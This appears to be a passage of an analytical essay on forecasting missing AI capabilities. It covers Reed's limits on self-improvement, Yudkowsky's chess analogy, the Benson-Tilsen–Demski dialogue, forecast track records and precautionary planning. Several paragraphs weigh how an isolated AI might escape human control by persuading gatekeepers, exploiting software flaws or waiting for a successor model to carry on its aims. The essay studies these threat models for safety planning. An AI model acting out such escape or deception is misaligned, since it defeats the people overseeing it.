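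Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice wouldn't fill the gap. The first is that an AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether its practice was making it better at the real task. He reports that even in programming, where automatic checks are unusually good, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, is that some of the information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows which product millions of customers will prefer until they have had the chance to choose, so no simulation can include their choices.

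He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes. He expects a superintelligence that has spent a year improving itself in a data centre to have much the same experience when it gets out.

Reed's first reason is the stronger one. The second proves less than he suggests, because people's past choices are a partial guide to their future ones. Records of old elections, product launches and court cases contain real feedback, and an AI can practise predicting the outcomes without being deployed. But it can't learn from these records how people would have responded to something nobody tried.

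In 2025, a commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, had already answered a similar worry by suggesting that AI systems be trained to forecast the results of AI experiments and rewarded for research ideas that turn out to work. These proposals are sensible, but they apply to AI research, where a data centre can supply the feedback. For other domains, the commenter said that superhuman AI researchers would work out a solution, even where people would have needed a long time. This answer relies on the on-demand assumption, which Reed disputes.

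AI systems' own performance has provided better evidence against Reed. He doubted that AI researchers in a data centre could develop a very good method of learning on the job, because they would have no sufficiently varied problems to test it on. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people need. This suggests that a system could enter a new environment with little relevant practice and improve quickly, provided that the environment responds quickly too. It doesn't refute Reed, because human developers were still involved in building Astra, and a grid game shows the result of every action at once. A fast learner might lose its first game of Twilight Imperium and win its fifth, but it might get only one attempt to escape from human control.

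Reed's argument also applies much more strongly to an isolated AI than to the company that owns it. A company that installs its system in 10,000 offices collects 10,000 working days of experience every day, although it still has to wait five years to learn how a five-year plan turned out. Reed expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, through widespread use in the economy. He thinks AI companies may take over whole industries one at a time, because running the businesses would be the surest way to get the feedback.

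## Forecasting from missing capabilities, and who must give evidence

Many people who expect AI to overcome its limits think it is a mistake to ask them how it will do so. They point out that we can often predict who will win a contest without knowing how. If the same is true of AI, a forecaster could expect Bostrom's isolated AI to escape without knowing what it would tell the gatekeepers or which software flaw it would exploit.

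### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky made this argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell them apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving that he gets into the car.

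He and Soares repeat the argument with a chess program, Stockfish 17, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website. They extend it to AIs that act in the real world, saying that as such an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goal.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. A player with a lead of D rating points has an expected score per game of

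1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 200-point lead gives 76%, a 400-point lead gives 91%, and an 800-point lead gives 99%. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames, so we can use it without foreseeing any of them. A critic who refused to believe that Stockfish would win until somebody listed its moves would be making a mistake.

### What the prediction rests on

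A 400-point lead summarizes past games. Suppose two players meet 100 times, with no draws, and one of them wins 91. Allowing for luck, the better player's true expected score is probably between about 85% and 97%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 300 to 600 points. After ten games we would know much less, and before the first game we would have no results from which to calculate a lead. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post similarly pointed out that we expect Kasparov to beat the next ordinary master because of his record against others.

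The airport example has a similar requirement, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well, and knows enough about the city. Knowing the city is a domain-specific capability, and according to the hammerspace objection, such capabilities can't be assumed without evidence. If the friend had just arrived in a country whose road signs he couldn't read, he would be just as clever and just as keen to reach the airport, but a cautious passenger wouldn't rely on him to drive there.

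The same commenter compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If we set a thermostat to 20°C, we can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The prediction holds only if the heater is powerful enough. On a night much colder than the installer allowed for, the room gets colder even though the heating stays on.

Ratings also apply only when both players start with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* considers AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and reached a rating of about 3,500. Against a grandmaster rated 2,500, it should score 99.7%. But if a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, starting without a queen would reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should then score 99.7%. This is a rule of thumb, and a strong program might do better than this estimate by setting traps. Still,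 an AI on an isolated computer starts with far fewer resources than its opponents, who can also switch it off.

But sceptics can't win the argument just by listing what a system lacks. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes chess positions that Stockfish misjudges, including a draw that it evaluated as a win. The program still beats every human, because a weakness matters only if the opponent can steer the game towards it. Likewise, an AI that is very bad at running a shop might never need to run one.

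AI forecasting offers a current test of how far a record in one domain carries over to another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that luck could easily explain. That record justifies a confident prediction about how AI will do on the next batch of similar questions. Alexander doesn't assume the same success on conditional questions, such as how the party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, and says researchers have to find out how the success declines as questions get less traditional.

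A record across many domains is evidence too. If AI had matched the best humans in 18 of 20 fields, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 19/22 chance, or 86%, that it would do so in the next one. But the rule assumes that the next field is like the others. AI has advanced fastest in fields where a program can check the answers, so its successes so far are a poor sample of the abilities a plan might require. There is no rating for persuading a wary gatekeeper, let alone for defeating humanity.

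### The "no blockers" intuition

Someone without a comparable record can argue from obstacles instead. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen describes often hearing the intuition that researchers have now dealt with the things that blocked current systems from becoming AGI, so AGI could arrive at any time. This would make sense if somebody had an AGI design that lacked only one part, and that part had just become available. Benson-Tilsen suspects that the people with this intuition have no design and don't think they need one. He answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is blocking it.

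Benson-Tilsen accepts that some things do work by default. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, pointed out to him that animal breeders succeed while understanding little of what goes on inside their animals. An engineer who has designed many similar gadgets can also assume that the next one will work unless she sees something wrong with it. Benson-Tilsen replies that most of the work in these cases is already done. The breeders started with animals that had evolved plenty of useful variation, and the engineer learned from earlier projects how to fill in the details. Nobody has built an AGI, so AI researchers have no comparable knowledge to draw on.

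The argument from markets is harder for him to answer. It holds that with so many people trying to build AGI, somebody will surely overcome whatever obstacles remain. He agrees that this is a reason to expect progress, but says it can't show that we already understand enough. He calls it an accounting mistake to conclude that no more discoveries are needed because somebody else will make them.

When nobody can name a gap in a project, how strongly that suggests there is none depends on how good the people looking are at finding gaps. Suppose we start out 80% sure that a project still lacks something essential. If an experienced bridge engineer, who would spot the gap nine times out of ten, finds nothing, the chance that there is one falls to 29%. Researchers who have never built the kind of thing they are assessing might spot it only two times out of ten, so if they find nothing, the chance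 falls only to 76%. Some gaps become visible only in use. Patel's complaint that models don't learn on the job, for example, came out of more than a hundred hours of trying to get work out of them.

Benson-Tilsen objects to the related intuition that "we just need X", where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning. The objection is that the first version of an idea is rarely the most powerful one, though people are tempted to think nothing else is missing once a paper presents some version of X. For example, a program that plays a board game against copies of itself is doing self-play, but children do self-play in a much richer sense, as did the competing animals from which human intelligence evolved.

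### Benson-Tilsen and Demski on the next five years

In their 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen pressed Demski to explain why he put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 as high as 50 to 60%. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the work then under way at OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030.

Demski argued partly from the companies' record of changing their methods. Models that only imitate human writing can't get far beyond what people write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024 it added training on problems with checkable answers, and a program can check performance far above the human level. Demski expected one or two more such changes before AI itself sped up the research.

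He also thought AI could speed up research a great deal without being very creative. A professor of AI might have a vision that takes generations of students 30 years to implement. If AI could write the code in a few weeks, people could try every neglected idea in the field and combine the ones that worked.

Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would produce the ideas that matter. Most researchers never have such an idea, he said, and giving them ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many. He also argued that people had noticed how capable language models were but had missed that writing fluent answers takes less general intelligence than everyone had thought. And he doubted that models could learn from text how to make discoveries, because mathematicians publish their proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts.

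Demski offered the analogy of water rising behind a dam. It had been less than an inch deep for a long time, but was now several feet deep and still rising exponentially. Benson-Tilsen answered that the flood came from another dam upstream, the store of human writing, which was now fully open. His own analogy was a carriage pulled by one horse, then two, then four, then eight. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but not by adding horses. Demski replied that the first flood might burst a second dam, if AI that had absorbed all of human research began to use it.

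Demski reasonably worried that "creativity" was becoming a name for whatever AI couldn't do yet, in which case no result could ever count against Benson-Tilsen's view. Benson-Tilsen, also reasonably, said that anyone who predicts the first bridge within a few years should have seen a proof of concept for its central parts. Companies' determination to build a bridge makes one more likely, but doesn't help much in predicting when one will be built.

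Demski then tried to spell out how an intelligence explosion could happen before 2030. He decided that AI capable of major innovation would have to come either from one or two more changes in training or from scale alone before the money ran short in about 2028. After writing this down, he lowered his probability from 50% to about 30%, which is still very high for an event that both men thought could kill everyone.

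Benson-Tilsen answered the complaint about creativity with three predictions. In the next few years, language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. The mathematical results of 2026 make the second prediction look doubtful. The first has held up better, since Xie's survey of OpenAI's proofs found old methods in new settings and no great new theory.

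### Multiplying conditions and multiplying routes

Some of the distance between 4% and 50% comes from the way people combine probabilities. Take the four requirements for acquiring a missing capability, with invented numbers. Say there is a 0.9 chance that a working method exists, a 0.6 chance that the system can find it if it exists, a 0.7 chance that it then has enough time and resources, and a 0.8 chance that it can tell when it has succeeded. Every one of these is more likely than not, but the chance of all four is

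0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.30.

Believers accuse sceptics of abusing this arithmetic. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, especially since it feels rash to give any step more than 90%. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Each number also has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which is easy to forget. A system good enough to find the right words will probably find them quickly, so its chance of having enough time might be 90% instead of 70%. That alone raises the total from 30% to 39%.

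Published criticism often consists of a list of conditions. According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the danger of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the aims we want, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. These are good questions, but their answers are connected, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them as if they were independent. For example, an AI would find it easier to take over a world that had handled the years before superintelligence badly.

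Sceptics reply that believers keep adding possible routes to a capability. If three routes are independent and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. With ten routes it is 97%, and ten are easy to think of. But the routes may share a requirement, as Bostrom's do if they all depend on self-improvement. The table shows the chance that at least one route works if each has a 30% chance overall but all share a requirement that has a 60% chance of being met.

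| Relationship between the routes | One route | Three routes | Ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| One shared requirement with a 60% chance | 30% | 53% | 60% |
| All succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Demski's two paths to an explosion before 2030 probably belong in the middle row. Both require that something close to current methods can produce major innovation, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

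Repeated attempts work like additional routes. If researchers had a 10% chance of success every year, they would have a 41% chance within five years and an 88% chance within twenty. This is the arithmetic behind Demski's game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries. He expects the yearly chance to fall after about 2030, because companies can't keep increasing their computing power so quickly, but even a falling chance adds up over enough years.

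### What forecasters got wrong

Since 2025, forecasters who doubted that missing capabilities would arrive soon have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months.

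Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with known answers. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. The table lists this and some other misses from his review. The time horizon in the third row is METR's measure of the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

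| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
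| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, have risen similarly. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, which may account for some of the gain, but few people would have guessed from the 8% that any model, even with tools, would score that high in under two years.

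The dialogue contains a good example. Demski, the optimist about capabilities, complained in 2025 that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove, and that newer versions made the same kind of mistake in ways that were harder to spot. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

Todd gives several reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he hedged between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a model's score doubles every six months, it takes two years to go from 3% to 48%, and most people will think for the first year that it can't do the task. Six months after reaching 48%, it reaches 96%. Real scores level off near the top, but a rise from 2% to 4% can still represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Finally, he had expected a wider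 gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Several sceptics have changed their minds in public. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed bad at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He withdraws this assessment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models have since solved important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but Wilson's results support his revised view.

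Much of the literature describes forecasts that underestimated AI capabilities. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 15%. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from Redwood Research, the same author raises it to just under 30%. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on tasks 24 hours long. It reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours early in the year.

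Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, checks the most prominent predictions and lists four misses among the five it could settle by September. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are a small and unrepresentative sample, but they show that forecasts can be far too early as well as too late. Opinion also moves with the latest release. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes many experts growing sceptical of short timelines during 2025, then suddenly beginning to predict an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026.

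### How the missing capabilities arrived

Given this record, when a critic says that AI can't do some well-defined task with checkable answers, it's now reasonable to expect AI to do it within a couple of years, even if nobody can say how. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, AI models won gold medals but failed to solve the hardest problem. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several systems got full marks the following July.

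But in nearly all these cases developers supplied the capability. They saw a weakness, collected problems, wrote programs to check the answers, and trained new models at great expense. One participant in the comments on Benson-Tilsen and Demski's dialogue thought that a large training run takes several months and that a company does roughly one at a time, after many small experiments to decide what goes into it. Another complained that Claude had run a vending-machine business worse than a high school student would. Someone replied that nobody had trained it for such work, and that companies would soon add similar tasks to their training. That is a sensible forecast about the companies, but future training doesn't help a model that needs the skill now.

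So the record strongly supports the claim that somebody will soon build a system that can do a given task, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a system which can't do the task will find a way when it needs to. Some evidence favours the second claim, since GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games as it played them, and better software has repeatedly brought out capabilities that a model already had. In these cases the missing capability was close to something the model could do, and feedback was immediate. But when OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had to invent a new training method by themselves, they got a small fraction of the gain that human researchers had achieved.

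An AI that can't persuade its gatekeepers this year might also wait, since its developers may well give next year's model that skill for ordinary commercial reasons. That route fits the record better than a sudden burst of self-improvement. However, the next model would have to share the first one's aims, and the developers would have another year to notice those aims.

The Redwood author expects the fastest gains on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Benson-Tilsen argues that benchmarks in general favour tasks that are short, easy to score and similar to one another, because it's hard to build benchmarks from other tasks. If he is right, the forecasts in Todd's review are mostly about the kinds of capability that arrive first, and we can't assume their lesson applies to five-year plans or political judgement.

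### Assuming a capability as a precaution

Safety planners often assume capabilities they don't expect a system to have, and they can be right to do so. Suppose that a second guard for the isolated computer costs $100,000 a year, that an escape would do $1 billion of damage, and that the AI could never get past two guards. Hiring the second guard makes sense if the chance that the AI would talk its way past a single guard is higher than 1 in 10,000. A manager who puts that chance at 1% should hire the guard and write the security plan as though the AI could do it, while still being 99% sure that it can't.

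In general, a capability is worth planning for when its probability is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A wrong "no" costs $1 billion here and a wrong "yes" costs $100,000, so the two mistakes don't deserve equal weight. But the probability still matters. If it were one in a million, the expected loss would be only $1,000 a year, far less than the guard costs. Somebody has to find out whether the probability is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million, and that takes the kind of evidence that people who raise the hammerspace objection ask for.

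Sometimes the cautious choice is to assume that an AI lacks a capability. Some plans for making AI safe rely on future AI systems to find the flaws in their successors. Overestimating those systems would be the more harmful mistake, so a careful planner assumes that they can't find the flaws until they have shown that they can. The same planner may assume that an AI is clever enough to fool a guard but not clever enough to inspect another AI. These assumptions are consistent as precautions, though it would be odd to make both as forecasts.

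The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His estimate for when AI will transform the world has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to a hundred years. He compares a government minister who hears about this uncertainty and settles on a comfortable date to a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano. Experts tell the mayor there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, and he carries on as if there won't be one, because the experts consider that possible too. Ord thinks it's no use waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, since it probably won't until the events are upon us. He wants governments to prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would suggest.

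Presenting precautions as forecasts does harm. Ord expects that many people who heard about *AI 2027* will treat its scenario as discredited if 2027 passes quietly, although its authors meant it as an illustration. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2028. By that estimate, AI probably won't reach that level by then, but the change would be so drastic that a 27% chance is an excellent reason to prepare.

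### What each side should offer

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that their claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. That may be a fair standard for the claim that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone, but it isn't fair for every claim about missing capabilities. After the last two years, predicting that AI will soon do something it can't do now is not extraordinary. The AI researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for AI to prove a famous theorem were also making a forecast, and it needed better support than it had.

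Someone who says that a system will acquire a particular capability should define the capability precisely enough for others to test it. They should also say how close the system already comes, what similar capabilities it has acquired before, and how long that took. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar request. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had defined its terms better and added some earlier milestones, so that outsiders could tell well before 2027 whether events were on course. The author put the chance that the prediction would come true at about 6%.

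Sceptics should say which input is missing and why developers can't soon supply it. Saying "It doesn't really understand" is not enough, because nobody can check it. Demski asked Benson-Tilsen whether someone could build a test of the ability to form new analogies. Benson-Tilsen called the demand for concrete predictions "kind of an annoying and bad question" when people use it to avoid thinking about a vague but important idea. He is partly right, because some real differences are hard to measure. But he did make three predictions, and without them nobody could have used the following year's developments to judge whether he was right.

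The clearest commitment came from a sceptic in the comments on the dialogue. He argued that language models were very bad at getting things done, citing their poor play at Pokémon and the vending machine. If they became competent at it, he said, he would put the chance of short timelines at 75% or more. When asked what would count, he agreed that he would change his mind if models could handle realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. He had also offered to bet on it. When METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in early 2026, some people objected that the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks, and one reader, commenting on *METR's 14h 50% horizon impacts the economy more than ASI*, dismissed the figure as noise. The sceptic still conceded a bet with Kokotajlo, which both men had hoped he would win, and wrote that he now thought very short timelines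 were more likely than not.
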